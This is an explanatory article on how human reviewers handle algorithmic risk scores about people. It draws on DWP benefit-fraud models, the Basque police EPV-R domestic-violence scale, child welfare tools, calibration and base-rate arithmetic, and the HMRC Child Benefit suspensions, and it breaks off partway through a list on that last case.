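# Human review of algorithmic risk scores and automated judgements about people

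## What risk scores are and where human reviewers come in

A risk score is a number or label that ranks a person by the estimated chance of a future event, such as a defendant reoffending, or a hidden fact, such as a benefits claimant having undeclared savings. Police forces, courts, child welfare agencies and benefits offices all use such scores, and they commonly give the assurance that software produces the score and a human makes the decision.

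Producing the score is a form of profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The software typically compares what an organisation knows about someone with its records of past cases and their outcomes. The result can be a probability, a rank or a band. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, gives the example of a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending.

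A confidence score is a system's stated estimate of how likely its own output is to be right. It looks like a risk score on a screen but measures something different. If the Durham tool had shown 60% confidence beside a suspect's "high" rating, the 60% would have been the estimated chance that the rating was right, not a measure of the suspect's risk.

To act on a score, an organisation needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a person or the system recommends an action. The data alone don't determine where to set it. An office with 10,000 claims and enough staff to check 500 may set the threshold to flag only the 500 highest scores, so that it reflects the staffing budget as much as anyone's judgement of risk. A recommendation goes further than a score by proposing an action, such as refusing bail, opening an investigation or stopping a payment. An override is a reviewer's decision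 that departs from the score or recommendation. Overrides can be mistakes, so a high number of them doesn't prove that the reviewers are doing well.

### Deciding, recommending and selecting

How much a reviewer can do depends heavily on where in the process the organisation has put the software.

Some systems make the decision themselves. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, uses automated decisions in some areas. Its minister Andrew Western acknowledged this in February 2026, in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The department tells claimants when software may have made a decision in their case and how to ask for a human to review it. The review happens only after the decision, and only if the claimant asks.

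Other systems make recommendations that a person must accept or reject before anything happens. Durham's custody officers, for example, saw each suspect's risk band but made the final decision themselves. The EDPS doubts that this is always enough to make the decision a human one. If an officer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it (a tendency known as automation bias), the process is effectively automated, even if the officer formally makes the decision. The briefing uses an existing term for this, "quasi-automation", and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it were fully automated.

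A selection system only picks which files somebody will open, without suggesting what the reviewer should conclude. In one respect this is the mildest use of a score, since the reviewer starts from the evidence. But being picked is already a consequence, because people may have to produce documents and wait for money. The reviewer also sees only the cases that the system picked, so she can clear somebody whose score was wrongly high but can't catch a case whose score was wrongly low.

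### A benefit claim under review in Britain

In November 2026 DWP confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model that helps to pick claims for review in Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, Dame Sarah Healey, the department's most senior civil servant, presented the model as a way for officials to prioritise cases and said that DWP would consider alternatives if it performed badly. The trial is part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that DWP set up in 2022 to find incorrect payments. In the 2025 Budget the government extended the programme to 2031 and added similar reviews of Pension Credit, a benefit for poorer pensioners, according to PublicTechnology's *DWP to extend benefit error review regime* (2025).

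DWP keeps some of the model's criteria confidential, on the ground that disclosure would harm the integrity of the benefit system. It is easier to see how an older DWP model works. Since 2022 the department has used machine learning to check requests for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people still waiting for their first regular one. According to the official transparency record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model takes live data from the claim and estimates the probability that the new request is fraudulent. DWP built it from the characteristics of past claims and the recorded outcomes of past advance requests. Counsel's *Good decision making* explains that requests above a threshold go to an employee, who looks through the available information and approves or declines the payment.

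Unusually, DWP does not show the employee the risk rating or reveal that a model generated the referral. It also sends the same staff a random sample of requests for the same check, as a control group. Employees cannot tell a high-risk referral from a random one, so they have no score to defer to. This also makes the comparison between the two groups fair, because the people judging them did not know the scores. On that comparison, the model was around three times more effective than random selection at identifying fraud risk in 2024–25.

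The ratio comes without the two rates behind it, so even the higher rate could still be low. DWP told a parliamentary committee that over three years its agents had rejected around 7,000 requests that the model had identified as high risk, for a modest direct saving of less than £5.0 million. The department provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. DWP credits its wider improvements in fraud control, which include the model, with preventing much larger losses.

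DWP also states in the record that a human always intervenes and decides. This is true of the requests that the model refers, but other requests can be paid without human review. The record compares payment times for the referred requests with those for requests "approved automatically", whose median payment time is a day shorter.

In February 2024 DWP's own analysts found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the advances model referred and in what happened after referral, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A disparity does not by itself show that the referrals were wrong, since error and fraud may also be unevenly spread. By December 2025 the department had concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model.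 The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the new trial, points to these disparities and asks whether historical data will carry them into the next model.

Once a claim has been selected for Targeted Case Review, people do the checking, and the work is fairly laborious. *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, a guide for welfare advisers by Stevens, describes the procedure at a time when DWP's risk unit chose cases by automation and data matching, without machine learning. Claimants can be reviewed only after they have received Universal Credit for six months. An agent asks the claimant for evidence of their circumstances and checks the award against it. If the award is wrong, DWP corrects it and recovers any overpayment, and it can also impose a penalty or prosecute. A claimant who disputes the result must ask DWP to reconsider before appealing to a tribunal. If DWP suspends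 payments during a review, the claimant cannot appeal against the suspension but can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether DWP acted lawfully.

DWP promises that a member of its staff will always make the decision on a case selected for review. This promise applies only after selection, so it leaves open whether any official looks at the model's choice and can decide that the claimant should not be reviewed.

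A minister's answer a few weeks earlier relied on the same distinction. An MP, Ben Spencer, had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion DWP had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood replied that the department uses no such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Her answer is consistent with the trial only because a case review counts as a check on accuracy. The difference is smaller for the claimant than it sounds, since a review can end in prosecution.

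### The 21% objection

The Administrative Fairness Lab's main complaint concerns everybody whose claim turns out to be fine. Only 21% of reviews, it argues, identify a payment error, so most of the people who go through an intrusive process do so for nothing. The department's own numbers bear the figure out. They appear in DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025):

| Financial year | Reviews completed | Claims found incorrect | Share |
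|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

About 906,000 reviews found nothing wrong. The 21% includes honest mistakes and underpayments by DWP as well as fraud, so a review that ends with a higher payment counts towards it.

The figure covers reviews that agents had finished by March 2025, so it is at most a baseline for the model on trial to beat, not a measure of how that model performs. The baseline may be low. Stevens reports that, according to the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government spending, the first year's 32% was close to what DWP found when it sampled claims at random. Selection at that stage was apparently little better than random, although the programme had begun with lower-risk claims from the pandemic. DWP had also expected to find errors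 in roughly 30% of cases over the programme's whole life, but by 2024–25 it was finding them in 20%.

DWP reasonably replies that the reviews save money. It estimates the savings to March 2025 at £1,168 million, or about £1,000 for every review, including the ones that found nothing. Part of that sum depends on an estimate of how long each overpayment would have continued undetected, so it is less certain than it looks, but even a heavy discount would leave a large amount. The Lab's objection still holds, because the savings go to the Treasury while the stress falls on claimants who had done nothing wrong. A model with higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the claims it flags really are incorrect, would help both by finding the same errors with fewer reviews.

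It is harder to establish how badly a needless review affects the person concerned. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the programme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 claimants who had been reviewed. The interviews led them to question whether DWP can keep the process fair as millions more people enter it. Twenty-two interviews cannot show how often reviews go badly, but they do describe claimants' experiences, which DWP's tables leave out.

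### Other scores in use in 2026

DWP tries to predict more than fraud. An algorithm scans the messages that Universal Credit claimants send to their case managers, about two million a month, for words that may indicate a risk of harm (PublicTechnology, *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm*, 2025). Another model identifies child maintenance arrangements that may be about to break down, so that caseworkers can step in early. The department estimates that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears (NAO, *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, October 2026). A wrong flag harms a family much less here than in a fraud check, so the same error rate might be acceptable.

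Some flags involve no prediction. In October 2026 DWP issued its first notice requiring banks to identify accounts that appear to break certain eligibility rules, such as those on savings. "A flag does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing," the department wrote in its release, *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*. The headline's emphasis on fraud could obscure that caution, which the official reviewing a flagged account needs to keep in mind.

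US states now face federal penalties if they make too many payment errors in SNAP, the food-stamp programme. Marketplace, a public-radio business programme, reports that states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems to scan applications for mistakes before benefits go out. The penalties give states a stronger reason to buy a tool quickly than to find out first how often it is wrong.

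The US Department of Health and Human Services invited child welfare agencies to apply by 13 July 2026 for a $6 million predictive analytics programme, with up to ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 each. These terms come from *The Number That Knocks* (PMC Intelligence Desk, 2026), an advocacy newsletter that opposes these tools and quotes from funding notice HHS-2026-ACF-ACYF-CA-0037. The notice lists "generating risk scores, forecasting maltreatment" among the uses.

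The best-known tool of this type has been running in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, since 2016. It gives each family reported to the county's child-abuse hotline a score from 1 to 20, which the call screener sees while deciding whether to open an investigation. A DWP employee checking an advance request sees no score. A person makes the decision at both agencies, but the screener has to weigh a score against what she has heard on the phone, and she may have only minutes to do it. She can protect a family from a bad score only if she notices the error and acts on it.

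## How a judgement about a person becomes a number

To notice that a score is wrong, a reviewer needs some idea of the right answer. This is hard because the people who build a risk score often replace the question the reviewer cares about with one they can answer from their records.

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether he will commit a crime if she lets him go. No database records every crime, so the developers of a risk score use arrest as a proxy outcome, a recorded event that a model learns to predict in place of the one people care about. They collect past cases in which they know whether the police made an arrest, and fit a statistical model that links arrest to facts such as age and criminal record. They then run the new defendant's details through the model to get a number. The judge may see it under the heading "risk of reoffending",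 although it estimates the risk of arrest.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) that a model can predict arrests accurately without predicting crime accurately. Over-policing also makes arrest records systematically worse for Black people. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, because it would only predict arrests more accurately.

Training data can also mislead because they reflect decisions that people were already making. Wang and colleagues give the example of a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of readmission. Their risk was lower only because doctors were more likely to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. Anyone who used the model to decide who needed less care would have chosen patients who in fact needed more.

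Some proxies cause little trouble because they are close to what the user wants to know. A court that wants to predict whether a defendant will turn up for his hearing can use its own attendance records, which measure almost the same thing. Proxies cause the most difficulty in gray-area judgements, on which informed people can reasonably disagree because the facts, standards or values are unsettled. Public bodies use scores for at least three such judgements: what sort of character a person has, whether something they did was illegal, and whether a future act is likely enough to justify stepping in now.

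### Character: "very intense jealousy" on a police form

When a woman reports her partner for violence, the Ertzaintza, the police force of Spain's Basque Country, uses a scale called EPV-R, which is meant to estimate the risk that he will seriously injure or kill her. The scale involves no machine learning. An officer marks up to 20 items as present or absent and adds up the points, to a maximum of 48. In the version that Echeburúa, Amor and colleagues (2010) published in *Escala de Predicción del Riesgo de Violencia Grave contra la pareja —Revisada—*, a total of 0 to 9 means low risk, 10 to 23 moderate and 24 or more high.

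"Very intense jealousy or controlling behaviour" is worth three points, as many as a threat with a weapon. The user guide, translated in *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022), describes a man who feels insecure because he intensely fears losing his partner, but it doesn't specify where ordinary jealousy ends. Oskar Fernandez, a chief inspector in the force, told AlgorithmWatch for *Basque Country* that jealousy is sometimes so "obvious" that nobody needs to be a psychologist to detect it. But officers also have to fill in the form for borderline cases.

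The answer does carry some information. When the developers built the original scale, officers had recorded very intense jealousy in 76.6% of the severe cases and 55.9% of the less severe ones. It follows that about 31% of the men marked as very jealous belonged to the severe group, compared with 15% of the others.

Another item concerns foreign origin. Under the user guide, it applies if the man or the woman comes from a foreign country or holds its nationality. Fernandez told AlgorithmWatch that it instead refers to people with "a culture other than the Western one", so a person from France would not count. AlgorithmWatch found no sign of a method or a list of countries for deciding this, which leaves the answer to the officer's opinion about culture rather than a fact that anyone could check against a passport.

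Echeburúa and colleagues found that the item had zero correlation with the rest of the scale, but they kept it for the scale's "psychological coherence" and gave it one point out of 48. That point can raise a man's score from 9 to 10, which moves him from low to moderate risk.

Zero correlation with the rest of the scale is also a slightly odd reason to give an item a low weight. Echeburúa and colleagues set all the weights this way, using 450 completed forms from 2008. An answer got more points the better it agreed with the other answers. They did not follow the men to see who became violent later. The original choice of items has a similar limitation. The developers compared 269 severe cases with 812 less severe ones, and a case counted as severe if it already involved a killing or attempted killing, a weapon or an injury. So they used the violence in the police file as a proxy for future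 violence. This comparison couldn't establish how well past violence predicts future violence, though it may well be a good guide.

In 72 cases that two officers scored independently, the correlation between their totals was 0.73. That is respectable for a form with so many judgement calls, but it leaves room for real differences between officers. Agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right, because two officers who share the same idea of jealousy will agree whether or not the idea is sound.

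The total also doesn't show how much the officer knew. The scale remains valid if he answers only 12 items, provided that they include six of the 11 worth three points, and he fills the gaps from a table. If he can answer six of those 11 and finds three present, he has observed nine points of risk, but the table raises this to 18. If every other item is absent, the points added for unanswered items move the man from low to moderate risk. According to Valdivia and colleagues, the judge who receives the result is not told that part of it is an estimate.

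The judge receives the result because the police include it in every report to the court. Officers may raise the level of risk but never lower it. The Ertzaintza, the Basque police, uses four risk bands, while the published EPV-R scale has three. A forensic protocol from Spain's Ministerio de Justicia also includes EPV-R among the tests for doctors who assess the risk to victims.

García Marcos, who co-wrote *Judging the algorithm*, was an examining judge in the region for 14 years. He recalls a woman whose partner watched her home from a bench and rang her bell at night. The scale had rated the risk as low, but he thought it was high and granted a protection order. EPV-R has an item for recent harassment, but it is worth only two points, and the guide's examples are threatening calls, repeated messages and pressure on children. The judge could give weight to behaviour the form barely covers.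 He tried to find out what such scores were based on, but could not.

One judge's recollection can't show how often the scale goes wrong. In the police's favour, Fernandez says that no victim under the force's protection has been murdered since 2011. But 20 women in the Basque Country were murdered in cases of gender violence between 2011 and 2020, and the public statistics don't record which of them had protection. Even if he is right, the reason may be the protection itself rather than the scale used to allocate it.

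### Legality: an irregular claim is not yet fraud

Suppose two people each receive £600 too much in benefits because a partner has moved in. One knew she had to report the change but did not. The other thought the rule applied only to married couples. Only the first committed fraud, because fraud requires intent. Their payment records are identical and do not show what either claimant intended.

A model therefore has to learn from something else, such as an official's finding that a claim was incorrect. That would be a good proxy outcome for a model meant to find incorrect claims, but calling the result a fraud score is misleading. DWP's case reviews also count honest mistakes as incorrect claims, so a model that predicted their results perfectly would still flag many people who had done nothing dishonest.

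Even the irregularity can be a matter of opinion. Two conscientious officials could disagree about whether a partner who stays four nights a week and pays no rent is living with the claimant as a couple. The database will store only a yes or no, which the model will treat as a fact.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-known example of officials failing to consider intent. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the system penalised dual nationality and low income, "treating them as proxies for deceit". Here the proxies were among the model's inputs, but the mistake is related, since neither dual nationality nor low income is evidence that a parent lied on a form. Wang and colleagues put the number of parents wrongly accused at 30,000.

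Of the three judgements, legality is the clearest for a human to review. The law specifies what the state has to prove, so the reviewer knows what evidence to look for, such as a false document, a warning that the claimant ignored, or a phone call in which she tried to report the change. That evidence may still be inconclusive.

### Likelihood: how probable is probable enough?

Now suppose a score has none of these defects. It predicts the right event and is well calibrated, so 30% of the people who score 30% go on to do the thing in question. Whether the state should act against someone with that score still depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

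There is a simple way to set this out. Let p be the probability that the person really is dangerous, or whatever the score predicts. If the state acts, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C(wrong action). If it does nothing, it will miss a real case with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C(missed case). Acting is the better choice when the second cost is larger than the first:

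p × C(missed case) > (1 − p) × C(wrong action)

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C(wrong action) / (C(wrong action) + C(missed case))

If a wrong action does 1 unit of harm and a missed case does 9, the threshold for acting is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At a risk of 10%, acting against 100 people would mean 90 wrong actions and leaving them alone would mean ten missed cases, so either choice would do 90 units of harm. If both mistakes do 1 unit of harm, the threshold rises to 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. A person with a score of 30% should therefore face action under the first set of values and be left alone under the second.

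Often nobody openly chooses how much weight to give each kind of error, but the weights can sometimes be inferred from the threshold. Valdivia and colleagues reproduce the error rates of the original EPV, the predecessor of EPV-R, which gave one point per item. Its developers considered several cut-offs and chose 10. The table below converts the rates into numbers of men, with some rounding at the cut-offs of 8 and 12, and adds up the weighted errors under each set of values.

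| Cut-off | Severe cases missed (of 269) | False alarms (of 812) | Total cost if both errors cost 1 | Total cost if a missed case costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94 | 284 | 378 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 140 | 151 | 291 | 1,411 |
| 12 | 191 | 49 | 240 | 1,768 |

If a missed severe case and a false alarm are equally bad, 12 is the best of these cut-offs. The developers' choice of 10 is best only if a missed severe case is between two and about three times as bad as a false alarm. If it is nine times as bad, 8 is the best cut-off, but it would be better still to ignore the scale and treat all 1,081 men as severe, which produces 812 false alarms and misses no severe cases.

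They called it a "reasonable equilibrium" between detecting severe aggressors and not labelling too many other men. It may be, but at that cut-off the scale missed 52% of the severe cases, and many people would say that leaving a woman in mortal danger is far more than three times as bad as wrongly calling a violent man high-risk. Others would want to know what the label leads to, since an extra phone call from the police is a small imposition and an order barring a man from his home is a large one. Neither psychologists nor programmers have special authority to decide how to weigh these errors.

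The formula assumes that action works, that correct decisions cost nothing and that a wrong action is equally bad for everyone. It also assumes that the state may trade one person's liberty against another's safety, which some philosophers and lawyers deny. Sabera argues in *Beyond "Fairness"* that predictive tools in criminal justice infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual. She thinks negative retributivism is the theory of punishment that best fits this right. Under that theory, the state may punish only people who deserve it, and nobody deserves punishment for a crime they are only predicted to commit. Changing the costs in the formula would not answer this objection. The EU has banned some kinds of crime prediction.

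### How a form can hide a disagreement

*Protecting Children, Preserving Families* (Scherz, 2011) describes what happened when a child protection department in California bought a tool to measure risk without having decided what it was willing to risk. Scherz spent six months there in 2005–06 and interviewed 37 people, most of them employees.

The department had to protect children and keep families together. These aims conflict whenever a child might be in danger at home, and the staff disagreed sharply about which should give way. One social worker said that children's safety was his first priority "no matter what". Another thought that growing up in foster care could harm a child more than the abuse they had left behind. Scherz found that whether a case went to court often depended on who happened to get it.

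Administrators hoped that risk assessment tools would make child-protection decisions more consistent. One tool added up points from 23 yes-or-no questions to classify a child's risk as low, moderate, high or very high. But nobody had specified what level of risk justified removing a child. One worker complained that, on the form then used to document decisions, he could mark every category "high" and close the case, or mark them all "low" and remove the child, and his supervisor would sign either.

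Scherz also attended a training day with 35 social workers. They spent two hours on the invented case of Lindsey Dutton, a three-year-old with injuries to her face and neck. Her father had allegedly injured her after she tried to intervene in a fight between her parents. The trainees worked through 12 factors about her immediate safety and 15 about the services the family needed. Scherz's group eventually agreed that Lindsey could stay with her mother if the two went to a shelter or the father moved out. The trainer then said the correct answer was foster care. When a new social worker objected that removal would itself be traumatic, the trainer would not debate this and gave her a pencil with a pink feather for "good thinking".

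Scherz's tablemates had told her that no further information would change their minds. They disagreed about how much danger a child should face in order to stay with her mother, and a longer list of risk factors could not settle that. Scherz draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who held that science can identify the best means to an end but can't choose the end. In her view, the tools let legislators avoid choosing between two kinds of tragedy, children who die at home and children whom the state needlessly takes from their parents. The choice fell instead to individual social workers, who could also expect the blame.

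Scherz's evidence is limited because it comes from one county 20 years ago. The generic tool in the training also had no formula for adding up the factors, so the exercise was not a fair test of tools that have one. Scherz accepts that such tools may predict maltreatment better than social workers can, but concludes that the benefit will be limited until somebody states how much risk is too much. Some newer scores predict whether a child will be removed from home, which is a further problem because removal depends on the same decisions that Scherz found so inconsistent.

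### Should anyone use such scores at all?

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a version of the view that people should make these judgements without a formula. His concern is individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without comparison to earlier cases or generalisation from them. A statistical model generalises from earlier cases, so it cannot provide this, and Binns argues that only human judgement can.

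This ideal differs from treating similar people alike, which computer scientists call individual fairness. Binns (2019) had argued that the two ideas contradict each other, although they look similar. To treat similar people alike, an official must first decide which facts make them similar and ignore the rest, which may include the one detail that matters, such as a man on a bench outside the house.

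Binns recognises that his ideal of individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, and that an organisation may apply human judgement unevenly, giving some people careful attention and leaving others to the algorithm. Another difficulty, arguably, is that officials generalise too. A judge who has seen 500 defendants can't treat the next one as though he were the first, so putting a human in charge makes individual justice possible but doesn't guarantee it.

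Wang and colleagues object more broadly to what they call predictive optimization, which means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. They raise seven objections. One is the mismatch between the proxy outcome and the real goal. Another is that a good prediction need not lead to a good decision. A model might correctly predict that a student will leave school, but if she is leaving because her family is moving to another city, extra tutoring won't keep her there. A decision can also change the outcome, as when a higher bail amount makes a defendant more likely to reoffend. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025), a working paper, also argues that designers should study how using a system affects people instead of treating prediction as an isolated task.

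The remaining objections are that the training data rarely match the people the tool will score, that social outcomes are hard to predict, that error rates differ between groups, that people can't properly contest the results, and that people learn to game the tool. Wang and colleagues checked all seven objections against eight tools in use, including COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, and found at least partial evidence for each objection. They concluded that such systems are illegitimate by default, so developers should have to justify them before critics have to prove harm. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they put the thesis slightly differently, writing that the systems "fail on their own terms".

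"At least partial" is a broad category. For one tool, which predicts life insurance risk, the evidence was partial or circumstantial on all seven counts. Wang and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to companies' secrecy. They may be right, but a lack of information doesn't prove the objection. Their argument also fits some of the scores in this area better than others. EPV-R uses no machine learning, and a fraud model estimates a hidden fact about the present rather than a future event. They acknowledge that the argument weakens as a system moves away from their definition. Still, it seems right to place the burden of proof on the developer, who has the data that the person being scored lacks.

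The best reply to all these critics is to ask what would replace the score. Social workers in Scherz's department used their own judgement, so what happened to a family depended on which social worker it got. Courts have the same problem. *Plus*, a mathematics magazine, describes a case in which an English Crown Court imposed a three-year community order and the Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. The judges disagreed about what the sentence was meant to achieve. Wang and colleagues concede that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, and that officials don't have to state their goals.

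A score's standard is at least written down. Echeburúa and colleagues published their weights, so anyone can see that jealousy counts for as much as a threat with a weapon, and can object to it. An officer who privately believed the same thing might apply it for 30 years without anyone finding out. This advantage depends on publication, and a judge who receives only the final band gets no benefit from it. Written rules that make no predictions can offer the same advantage. Wang and colleagues suggest returning to such rules in some cases, or drawing lots among people who meet a minimum standard when a resource is scarce. They admit that a lottery would be a poor way to set bail.

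A sensible agency could draw on both sides by publishing its standard, including how serious it considers each kind of mistake, and letting officials depart from it if they put their reasons in writing. People would still disagree about how much risk is too much, but legislators and the public could take part in the argument.

### What the reviewer has to check against

Some errors in a score are ordinary, and a reviewer with access to the file can find them. She can see that the officer entered the wrong nationality, that eight of the 20 items are blank or that the arrest on record belongs to somebody else. In a fraud case she can look for evidence of intent. In each of these examples, some fact would show that the score is wrong, even if that fact is hard to find.

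No fact settles whether a man's jealousy is "very intense" or only intense, or whether a 30% chance of violence is enough to bar him from his home. A reviewer who disagrees with the score on these points is applying a different standard, not correcting an error. A supervisor can't tell whether her decision or the score was right unless the organisation has already stated the standard.

Waiting to see what happens often won't show whether a score was right. If the police protect a woman because her partner scored 30 and he never attacks her, the score may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

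## What a risk or confidence score tells the reviewer

Suppose a probation officer opens a file and sees the number 18 beside a man's name. It might mean an 18% chance that he will reoffend, which could make him a fairly low risk. It might be a system's 18% confidence that it has found the right man's criminal record, in which case the record probably belongs to somebody else and any risk score that relies on it is worthless. Or it might be a rank on a scale that stops at 20, which would put him near the top.

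Ranks are especially easy to misread, because 18 out of 20 looks like a mark of 90%. If each value on the scale covers an equal share of past cases, a rank of 18 puts a person above 85% of them. It doesn't show how often people with that rank reoffend, which could be 60% in one population and 3% in another. Someone will also rank highest even in a group where nobody is dangerous. On the child welfare score in Douglas County, Colorado, the highest value means a 35% chance of the predicted outcome, so most families who receive it will not experience that outcome.

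US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had a scale of this type, the Hurricane Score, which rated people from one to five on how likely they were to disappear while living in the community during their immigration cases. ICE began using it in February 2019 and has now retired it, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). An officer who saw a 5 knew that the person was in the highest category, but couldn't tell from the number alone whether one in ten such people absconded or nine in ten. Likewise, 24 points out of 48 on the Basque police form doesn't mean a 50% chance of the predicted outcome.

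Percentages are clearer, but the reviewer still needs to know what event and time period they refer to. A 30% chance of arrest for any offence within two years is very different from a 30% chance of a violent attack this month, yet a screen can show both as "30%".

### What a calibrated score promises

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. An organisation can check it by grouping past cases by score and counting how often the predicted outcome occurred in each group. If 1,000 defendants scored 30% and the police later arrested 300 of them, the score was calibrated at that value. If the police arrested only 150, the score overstated the risk by a factor of two.

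Calibration is worth having, but a calibrated score may not help a reviewer tell cases apart. Imagine a benefits office where 2% of claims are fraudulent. Software that gives every claim a score of 2% is perfectly calibrated, but no investigator could use it to decide which claim to open. A useful score also has to separate the cases, with high scores going mostly to fraudulent claims and low ones to the rest. Statisticians call this discrimination, which here has nothing to do with prejudice.

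Even a score with both properties can leave the outcome of a single case very uncertain. Suppose ten defendants each score 30%. If the judge releases them all, she should expect about three to be arrested, but she can't tell from the score which three. If she detains them all, she will probably have locked up about seven people who would not have been arrested. Whether one defendant is later arrested is also weak evidence of whether his score was accurate, because a 30% risk is consistent with either outcome.

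Calibration across a whole population can also hide errors about the groups within it. Suppose 1,000 defendants score 30%, and half of them have a permanent address. The police later arrest 100 of the 500 with an address and 200 of the 500 without one. The overall arrest rate is 30%, matching the score, but the score is too high for people with an address, whose rate is 20%, and too low for those without one, whose rate is 40%.

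A judge reading a risk score might want to treat a permanent address as a point in the defendant's favour. That would be right if the score left out addresses, but if it already accounted for them properly, she would be counting the same fact twice and making a good estimate worse. So a reviewer needs to know which facts went into a score before she can adjust it sensibly. The safest adjustments use facts that could not have been included, such as a hospital letter showing that the defendant broke both legs last week.

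A reviewer cannot tell from the screen whether a score of 30% is calibrated. *Believing or doubting* (Barot, 2024), an article for France's data protection authority, describes an experiment in which Green and colleagues gave people descriptions of offenders with a risk of reoffending shown as a percentage. The participants then made their own estimates, which were less accurate than the algorithm's. They also could not judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been.

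### Why most flags can be wrong

Misreadings are most serious when the predicted outcome is rare. The base rate, which is how common that outcome is among everyone scored, strongly affects what a flag means.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 benefit claims, 2% are fraudulent. The software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones, which would be a respectable performance. A reviewer then examines every flagged claim. She clears half of the honest ones and mistakenly clears a tenth of the fraudulent ones.

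| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Share fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Flagged by the software | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| Still flagged after review | 1,440 | 4,900 | 23% |

The software's precision is 1,600 / (1,600 + 9,800), or 14%. About six in seven flagged people have done nothing wrong.

Software that "catches 80% of fraud" flags 80% of fraudsters. A reviewer may misread this as meaning that a flagged claimant is 80% likely to be a fraudster, when she needs to know what share of flagged people are fraudsters. The vendor could mislead her further, without lying, by advertising an accuracy of 90%, since the software classifies 89,800 of the 100,000 claims correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of the claims are fraudulent.

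The reviewer's correct-override rate, the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, is 50%, so she clears 4,900 honest people. Her wrong-override rate, the share of right outputs that she overrides, is 10%, so she also clears 160 cases of fraud. Her review improves the precision of the flags, but more than three-quarters of the people she leaves flagged are still honest. To raise the precision to 50% without missing any more fraud, she would have to clear 85% of the wrong flags.

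Odds give the same result more quickly. Before the software runs, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The software flags 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8, to 8 to 49, a probability of 14%. The reviewer upholds 90% of correct flags and 50% of wrong ones, so her decision to uphold a flag multiplies the odds by 1.8, to 14.4 to 49, a probability of 23%. The probability is still low because very few claims are fraudulent to begin with and her judgement is weak evidence.

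With a different starting point, the same software would look much better:

| Base rate of fraud | Right flags per 100,000 claims | Wrong flags per 100,000 claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,600 | 9,800 | 14% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |
| 20% | 16,000 | 8,000 | 67% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 5,000 | 89% |

The last row matters because developers sometimes test software on a sample with equal numbers of fraudulent and honest cases. Software with 89% precision in that test can have 14% precision in the office, even if it works equally well in both places. An agency that buys a tool from another agency should ask about the base rate there before relying on the reported precision.

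A precision of 14% can be acceptable. By the threshold formula given earlier, acting on all of these flags makes sense if a missed fraud is more than about six times as bad as a wrong action. That may well be true if the action is a polite phone call, but it is much harder to believe if the action is stopping somebody's money.

### Child Benefit and the missing return journeys

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), Britain's tax authority, pays Child Benefit, which parents can normally lose if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2021 it realised it could compare its claims with the Home Office's airline data to find parents who had gone abroad and not come back. A 2024 pilot prevented an estimated £15 million in incorrect payments. HMRC began the first full rollout in August 2025 and had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC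 must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*.

Many of these parents had never left the UK, or had left and returned. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) explains that the data did not reliably record the return of people who flew out and came home to Northern Ireland through an airport in the Republic of Ireland. Polish Express, drawing on the Guardian's reporting, mentions a parent who lost the benefit over a flight the family could not take because the child had an epileptic seizure at check-in.

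The reported number of wrong suspensions changed several times:

- In late 2025, 63% of the parents were legitimate claimants, or at least 15,000 people, according to The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'*.
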